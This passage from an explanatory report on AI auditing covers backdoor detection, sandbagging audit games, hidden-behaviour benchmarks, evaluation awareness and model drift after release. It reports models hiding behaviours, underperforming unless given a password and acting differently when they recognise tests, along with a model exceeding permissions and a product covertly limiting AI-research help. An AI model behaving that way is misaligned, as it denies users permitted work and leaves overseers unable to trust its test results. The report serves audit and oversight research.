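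That probe gives a warning only when somebody supplies the trigger. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger itself, using language models' tendency to memorize training text. When the scanner feeds a poisoned model the markers from its chat template, the model often writes out pieces of the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner cuts candidate phrases from these pieces and ranks them by how much each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how much it narrows the range of likely answers.

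*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, a false-alarm rate of about one in five would be compatible with that result, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Microsoft says the scanner has more trouble with triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code, and that it cannot work through an API.

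Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead compare the suspect with a second model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. An auditor reads the top-ranked groups for clues.

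They tried this on a model that quoted Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 means that every relevant group ranks above all the others, and a random order scored 0.18. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the ranking scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method needs some prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers asked for a few groups of such prompts when they generated the pool. They argue that any large collection would contain similar groups, which seems plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string.

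Fine-tuning lets an auditor measure what a model can do after someone has undone its safety training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples was enough to undo it. Training records help with problems that leave little trace in behaviour, because they let an auditor look for poisoned data or check whether the developer removed the documents it claims to have removed.

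### Searches for planted behaviour

To find out how often auditors succeed, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people, or an AI agent, to find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such an exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with staff from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

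A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging and which were honest. They could read transcripts, try prompts and probe the activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The organizers then allowed training and another 80 person-hours, and the team classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

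The failure was partly limited to detection, since training on a single correct answer to an evaluation question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Some of the honest models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An assessor measuring how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because the relevant score is the one after training. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password may be easier to get around than sandbagging that arises by itself. They also warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few for statistical guarantees.

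In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens during each investigation and ended with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

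| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

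In the three most successful setups, the helper is a second AI model that writes many varied prompts. Without this helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, mainly because the agent seldom used them well. The adjustment for honesty, which requires the weights, did harm because the adjusted models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that real faults could be harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant these behaviours leaves a compact trace. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not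 measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten hides a behaviour of this kind and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model is hiding one from 10% to about 4.5%. At the success rate for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%.

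### Tests that look like tests

Fixed weights give the same probabilities whenever they receive the same input under the same settings. A model can therefore behave better in a test than in use only if the two look different to it, as they often do to current models.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The transcripts were from a collection of 746, with 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

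Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked to look, provided it answers honestly. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a provider's traffic. The verdicts also depended on which model wrote the transcript, and every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

Models also remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of tests early in its training and 80% by the end. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate of such remarks for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models, and adds that Claude Mythos 5 does not always show in its text that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because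 the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous robot tasks and examined episodes in which their reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a simulated robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but blatantly dangerous tasks could have prompted both suspicion and care. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably expected to pour a liquid as part of the test, and it did so.

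Experiments that directly alter a model's recognition that it is being tested give mixed results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of this recognition led to modest increases in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. Anthropic could not tell whether this meant the model behaves worse in real use, or that noticing a suspicious set-up is part of how it spots misuse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effect of such changes varied in size and direction from model to model. In another, adding or deleting remarks about a test had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

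A clean result is still evidence, but the assessor has to discount it. Suppose the model recognized 80% of the 3,000 requests as tests and would have refused those regardless of how it behaves in real use. Only the other 600 are evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.5% instead of 0.1%, or 5,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. The discount is hard to calculate in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring recognition and found that they barely agreed. It recommends rewriting test prompts to look like real use and reporting how the results change, which anyone who has the files can do.

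### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that sending queries to a model is not enough for a rigorous audit, though as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could then do little else. Queries can show that a failure exists, but a finite number of them cannot guarantee anything about the rest of a model's behaviour without further assumptions. The rule of three, for example, assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Understanding the computation inside the model could in principle provide evidence that a failure does not exist. For instance, if no classifier could predict from a model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than any number of neutral answers.

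Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper claims that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that claim looks weaker now that models can often distinguish tests from real use.

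White-box methods also have limits. In *AuditBench* they did worse than the best black-box tools, and on the models trained most strongly against confessing, they did worse on average than plain chat. The probes in the sandbagging game correctly flagged one model but also made errors on double negatives. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made small models switch from English to French or German. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch. An auditor who found such a feature would know that the model reacts to a phrase but might still misjudge how it responds. Casper and colleagues themselves call thorough analysis of large models an unsolved problem.

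None of this justifies withholding the weights from auditors, who can also run every black-box test on them. The best tools in *AuditBench* count as black-box because they use only text, but they need control over the chat format, which a commercial endpoint may not offer. Retraining, the most useful method in the sandbagging game, requires either the weights or a provider willing to do it. But because the tools are immature, nobody should be reassured by the words "white-box audit" on a certificate until the auditor says which methods it used and how well they work on planted faults.

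### How to word the result

An assessor who searches for hidden behaviour or for ways past the refusals can report what the search did and did not find. For example, the assessor could fairly write, "Three auditors with access to the weights spent 240 hours on the model with hash *h*, using the methods listed, and found no hidden behaviour." The hours mean little alone, since the blue team in the sandbagging game spent just as long and misjudged three of five models. The statement is much more useful if it includes how often the same methods find deliberately planted faults.

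A numerical limit works better when the concern is accidental failure among ordinary users. The assessor might write, "The model complied with none of 3,000 requests drawn at random from this pool, so its failure rate on the pool is below 0.1% with 95% confidence." The assessor should not use this number in an argument about attackers. The pool should be public, or at least open to inspection, and the report should say how easily the model recognizes the pool's requests as a test.

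Testing can rarely justify a claim that a behaviour is absent, but it can when there are few possible inputs. A clinic might use a model only to sort patients by a form with twelve yes-or-no questions, which has 4,096 possible inputs. If the operator fixes the weights, software and hardware and always takes the most probable token, an assessor can run all 4,096 and report that the model never sends a patient with chest pain home. If the form also has a box for comments, there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

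## How can the model people use differ from the one that was tested?

The clinic in the last example could test every input because it kept the weights, software and hardware fixed. Customers of a hosted model control none of these. The model they use may differ from the tested one at release, and the developer may later change it again without changing its name.

### Earlier checkpoints

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Outside testers who want results by release day often have to test one of these checkpoints, and training may continue after they finish.

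In April 2026 UK AISI reported on a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI then received a newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that the newer checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

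Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides broader evidence, combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks and treating the two versions as separate models. The version that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and some commentators had concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI's view is that they weren't necessarily wrong, but were talking about a version the partners did not have.

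UK AISI's first result was therefore accurate for the checkpoint it tested but probably understated the released model's abilities. Abilities tend to grow with further training, so an early test will usually underestimate how dangerous the released model is. Further training could also make the model refuse requests more or less often. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", so Epoch AI had to work out which one each benchmark score belonged to. For example, its figure for Microsoft's CTI-REALM comes from the early version and its figure for ExploitBench from the later one.

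### Special variants

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers in head-to-head contests. Meta had entered it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They soon noticed that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well in the contests.

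LMArena said that Meta had customized its entry "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 contest results, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules. The downloadable version then did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized entries, and that Meta had labelled this one as optimized for conversation. A careful reader could have found out that the variant was special, but not how far it differed from the download. The score described how much LMArena's voters liked a chat-tuned variant. It did not describe the weights that developers were about to build products on. If the leaderboard had printed a file hash beside the score, anyone with the download could have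 seen that the two did not match.

A separate name helps people tell two versions of a model apart, if they notice it. In February 2026, Google announced a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that is better at choosing a developer's own tools (Google, 2026, Gemini API release notes). This version has a separate endpoint, with "customtools" added to the end of the ordinary name. A tester who copies the full name into a report will not confuse the two.

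### Safeguards switched off

A tester with special access to a hosted model can choose whether to leave its filters on. A result without filters describes the model alone, while a result with them describes the whole service, and readers can easily confuse the two. This distinction applies to CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. In the sentence reporting these results, the phrase about safeguards applies only to Sol. If both models ran without safeguards, the comparison shows that Astra is much better behaved. If Astra ran with them, they may account for part of the difference. In either case, the 48% doesn't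 describe the version of Sol that customers used, which had the safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to trusted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers that block requests or answers that look dangerous, so comparing the two makes the effect of safeguards easier to see. On CyScenarioBench, a set of hacking tasks that a model must complete from start to finish, Epoch AI lists Mythos 5 at 36.7% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6%.

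The higher figure is a fair estimate of what a Fable 5 user could achieve after defeating every safeguard. A user who did not defeat them would have many of the requests blocked, and Anthropic now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That user's success rate would probably be nearer the lower figure, or below it if Opus 4.8's own safeguards also blocked some of them. An assessor needs the higher figure to judge the risk from skilled attackers and the lower one to judge what the product does for most people.

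### The software around the model

A model that acts over many steps needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides how much of its earlier work it can still see. The harness can greatly affect the model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

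The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces the conversation with a compact version when it gets too long. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

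| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Differences in effort explain very little of the gap between the headline scores. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores still differ by about 36 points. Astra scores higher with the Adapter at zero effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

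OpenAI had examined the cause two months earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost access to its earlier moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its diagnosis.

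Many readers nevertheless saw Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW also printed in its launch coverage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Astra's score came from the Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models. Astra then scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

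Astra scored 62.7% under a minimal interface that treats all companies alike. ARC Prize regards this as the score to use for comparing models, but it does not reflect Astra as OpenAI deploys it. The 99.9% score comes closer, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. But that score would not apply to a customer's program that uses OpenAI's older interface and discards the reasoning. Neither score measures what Astra can do with more help. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and it built map readers, search programs and planners for particular games.

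A test of dangerous abilities should usually use the harness that gets the most out of the model, because an attacker is free to build it. Token budgets matter for the same reason. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tests, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed.

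### Changes after release

Even if a test result accurately describes the released model, it may soon be out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested language models for bias in choosing startups to invest in, and returned a year later to the four models from the first round. The providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different.

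Facchini distinguishes two ways the model people use can come to differ from the one that was tested. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind the name but changes how it serves it, for instance its filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or removes the model behind the name. There are documented cases of changes to every part of the configuration, from the weights to the routing.

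The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 changed the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis relay OpenAI's explanation that the training had overemphasized short-term signs of user approval. Meta did something similar with its LMArena variant, but it gave the variant a separate name, while OpenAI put the update into a product people were already using. A test from the four days before the rollback describes a model that OpenAI has withdrawn. Tests from before the update may apply again, although outsiders can't check whether the rollback restored exactly the same model. The case also shows that Facchini's distinction can be hard to apply from outside. New weights behind an old name count as product drift, but OpenAI didn't announce a new model to users.

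System prompts are easier to change than weights, since the provider only has to edit some text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites statements by xAI about three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on X. If only the prompt changed, a hash of Grok's weights would have matched before, during and after each incident. A tester who used xAI's developer interface might also have seen nothing unusual, because the prompt for the chatbot on X need not apply there. If an edit is unauthorized, auditors can't rely on the company's own account of which prompt it is serving either, because that account will be wrong until the company notices the edit.

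Fixing a fault can also make it harder to investigate. In late December 2025, reports that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors led the European Commission to open proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI then deployed to stop them.

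A provider can change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers. Chauvin and colleagues, summarizing Anthropic's own report, write that the faults went undetected for weeks and at their worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The causes included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers.

A fault like this is hard to detect in an ordinary safety test. Suppose a model normally complies with 2% of dangerous requests, and a fault raises that rate to 7% on a random 16% of requests. The overall rate is then 2.8%. In a test of 400 requests, the assessor would expect about 11 failures instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detection is even harder if the router keeps sending the same customer to the same server, because an assessor on a healthy server would never see the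 fault, even though a few customers would encounter it constantly.

Anthropic openly changed Fable 5 for safety reasons after releasing it on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

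Anthropic's account describes the new classifier and mentions no change to the underlying model. If the weights did stay the same, the results of a June test of those weights would still apply in July, but the results of a test of the service would not. The service now refused more requests, both dangerous and harmless. Its scores on programming tasks could also have fallen, since a weaker model answers whatever the classifier blocks. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence about techniques that nobody had reported yet. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, which is the right response to such a change, but assessors can do this only if the developer tells them about the change.

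Redirection replaces the whole model at once. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests to "gemini-3.7-flash" would automatically go to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests to "gemini-3.5-flash" to gemini-3.6-flash. Both names contain version numbers, so a developer could reasonably have expected each to keep referring to the same model, unlike an alias such as "gemini-flash-latest", which Google repoints by design. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, with an introductory price that was due to last until the end of December.

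The old name now returns a model with different abilities. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the newer model scores 90.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 81.6% for the older one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the newer model scores slightly lower, at 45.4% compared with 45.7%. Most customers will probably welcome the change, but anyone who had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash for a particular use would now be running a model they had never tested, without having changed their program.

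Google, by contrast, shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026 and told developers which newer models to use. For anyone who relies on an old test, a model name that stops working is safer than one that redirects to another model. An error forces customers to choose a new model and may also prompt them to test it, whereas a redirected request returns a normal answer.

### One name, several configurations

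Two people who use the same model name on the same day can also reach different systems. Ristea and Mavroudis call this context-dependent serving. Their examples include staged rollouts, experiments in which a provider gives different versions to different groups of users, separate deployments for different jurisdictions, and policies that apply only to certain accounts.

A staged rollout of a new model does little harm to a safety claim. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first and then, over several days, to paying ChatGPT users and to customers of its API, Microsoft Azure and AWS. During the rollout, anyone who requested Astra by name got either that model or no model. Safety claims are harder to support when a provider gradually introduces a new configuration under a name that people already use. If 5% of accounts have the new configuration, an auditor with three accounts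 has about an 86% chance of seeing none of it, however many requests each account sends. The rule-of-three limits would then apply only to the configuration those accounts reached.

Access can depend on a customer's history. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. An existing customer can still repeat a test, but an auditor with a new account can't, even though Google has not changed or withdrawn the models. In Ristea and Mavroudis's notation, the identifier resolves to a configuration for the customer and to ⊥ for the auditor.

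The model people get can also depend on who they are. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Had it been able to check, access under the same model name would have depended on the customer's nationality. Those controls restricted access to the models, but a provider could also use a different filter in each country, and a tester in London would not know what people in Delhi were getting.

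Some providers give customers they trust a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gives its less restricted version a separate name, Mythos 5, which keeps the two versions' test results separate. If a provider removed the filters for approved accounts but kept a single name, a tester with an approved account would measure a more compliant model than the public could use, and might not realize it.

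Fallback models can change which model answers within a single conversation. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Suppose an assessor sends 400 dangerous hacking requests to Fable 5. The classifier blocks 300 of them, and Opus 4.8 refuses 290 of those. Fable 5 itself refuses 95 of the remaining 100. The service has refused 385 of the 400 requests, but Fable 5's own training accounts for only 95 of those refusals. If Anthropic later changed the fallback model, the total could change even if Fable 5 and its classifier stayed the same. An assessor should count each model's answers separately, which is possible because users are notified when the fallback model is used.

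At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that applied without notifying the user. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic's system card described a policy of identifying requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limiting the model's effectiveness on them. After researchers and developers protested, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. Goldman (2026) reported the reversal in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* on 10 June, a day after the release. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research on the first day could have recorded an artificially low score and mistaken it for the limit of the model's ability.

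### Routine change and deliberate substitution

Research on identifying hosted models has mostly considered dishonest providers, such as a company that charges for a large model but serves a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis treat ordinary maintenance as the more basic problem. Providers fix bugs, move traffic between machines, tighten filters and retire old models, and none of this requires bad faith. None of the post-release changes described above is known to have been a company's attempt to pass off one model as another. The closest to bad faith were the prompt edits by rogue employees at xAI, which seem to have deceived the company as well as its users.

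Some cases fall between honest maintenance and deception. Meta labelled its LMArena entry as experimental, and Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden restriction in the system card. Both companies disclosed the relevant fact where many people relying on the model would not see it. A rule that prohibited only secret substitution would probably not have covered either case.

After either kind of change, an old test result no longer applies to the current service. The provider's motives don't matter to somebody who wants to reuse the March result for "m-latest", and the answers don't reliably reveal those motives. A faulty server could cause the same decline in quality as a host's deliberate switch to a cheaper model.

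What an assessor can do next depends heavily on whether the provider is honest. An honest provider can publish a dated list of changes, as Google does, and tell assessors when to test again. Its mistakes also tend to leave traces that a repeated test might pick up. Assessors can't rely on a dishonest provider's list of changes, and repeated tests become less reliable too. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a "concealed update", in which the provider knows or guesses which questions a tester will ask and tunes the new configuration to answer them as the old one did. The provider might even claim that it has substituted nothing, because it classifies the new configuration as the same system.

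Routine changes often leave the tested property unchanged or improve it. Fable 5's new classifier almost certainly made the service harder to misuse, so a refusal rate measured in June probably understates the rate in July. But someone could only work this out by reading Anthropic's description of the change, since the name was the same in both months. The classifier also made the service less useful for debugging, so a June result on programming would overstate performance in July.

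## Can an outsider tell that an endpoint has changed?

Anthropic told its customers when it gave Fable 5 a new classifier. A customer who gets no such notice can check for changes by examining the metadata the provider attaches to its answers, or the answers themselves. The metadata is easier to collect but has been of little use so far. The answers contain more evidence, but the same request can get different answers, so a tester needs statistics to distinguish a change in the endpoint from ordinary variation.

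### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI attaches a short code, called system_fingerprint, to answers from an older version of its API. OpenAI says in its documentation that the code identifies the backend configuration behind the answer, and it has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether the code is stable enough for that use. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in runs of 100 from one US account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so nothing on their side could explain a different code.

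| Model name | Share of answers with the commonest code | Distinct codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated snapshots returned dozens of codes each. For the steadiest, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, two answers picked at random from the two months would have different codes at least 81% of the time, so a developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have been investigating almost constantly.

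These numbers are poor evidence that the weights changed. If every code meant new weights, OpenAI would have served 37 versions of a two-year-old snapshot in two months. The codes much more likely vary because many servers run slightly different software or hardware, and Ristea and Mavroudis treat the variation as this kind of noise. They did not test whether answers with different codes differed in content. A few of the new codes may have marked a real change to a model, but an outsider could not identify them because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on.

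The codes do give some evidence of which model is behind a name. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias led to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. If OpenAI had redirected the alias to one of them, a tester would probably have noticed a different set of codes. But OpenAI now lists the field containing these codes as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

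### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. For each possible next token *i*, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit. At temperature *T*, the probability of picking that token is

*P*(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the token with the highest logit more likely, and at zero the sampling code always picks it. The same request should then get the same answer every time.

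An unchanged endpoint often gives different outputs for the same prompt because its logits fluctuate. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different processors. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the log probabilities of the possible first tokens fluctuated around their averages.

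Small fluctuations can produce different text, since one different token affects everything after it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared hosted versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with local copies, using 100 prompts and always taking the most probable token. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly, so a word-for-word comparison would have wrongly flagged every host.

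A tester therefore has to judge whether the answers from two dates could come from the same probability distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats several API audits as versions of this problem, known in statistics as two-sample testing. The tester collects answers on both dates and computes a statistic measuring how much they differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if nothing has changed, and a p-value below 5% conventionally counts as evidence of a change. At that threshold, hourly tests of an unchanged endpoint would produce more than one false alarm a day on average, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter one.

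### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, uses the log probabilities (logprobs) that some endpoints return for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A logprob contains much more information than the token itself. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, a tester who sees only the text needs many answers to notice, but one who sees the logprob can notice almost immediately. The method has four steps.

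1. The tester sends the prompt "x" to the endpoint *N* times, asks for a single token of output, and records the logprobs. The tester does the same at a later date.
2. Each answer lists only the top tokens, so a token may be missing from some answers. The tester fills each gap with the lowest logprob in that answer, because the true value can't be higher.
3. For each token, the tester averages the logprobs from each date and compares the averages.
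4. The tester pools all 2*N* answers, splits them at random into two groups of *N* many times, and computes the same difference for each split.

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average logprobs of token *i* on the two dates, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen, the statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 in March and −0.52, −1.10 and −2.70 in September. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so *S* is 0.14. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester can conclude that something changed. The tester can use this procedure, called a permutation test, without knowing how the averages usually fluctuate.

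Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of the weights, or adding random noise. They measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. The costs below are for one round of queries an hour for a year, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

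| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the main advantage of logprob tracking over the questions is its lower price. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a monitoring project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

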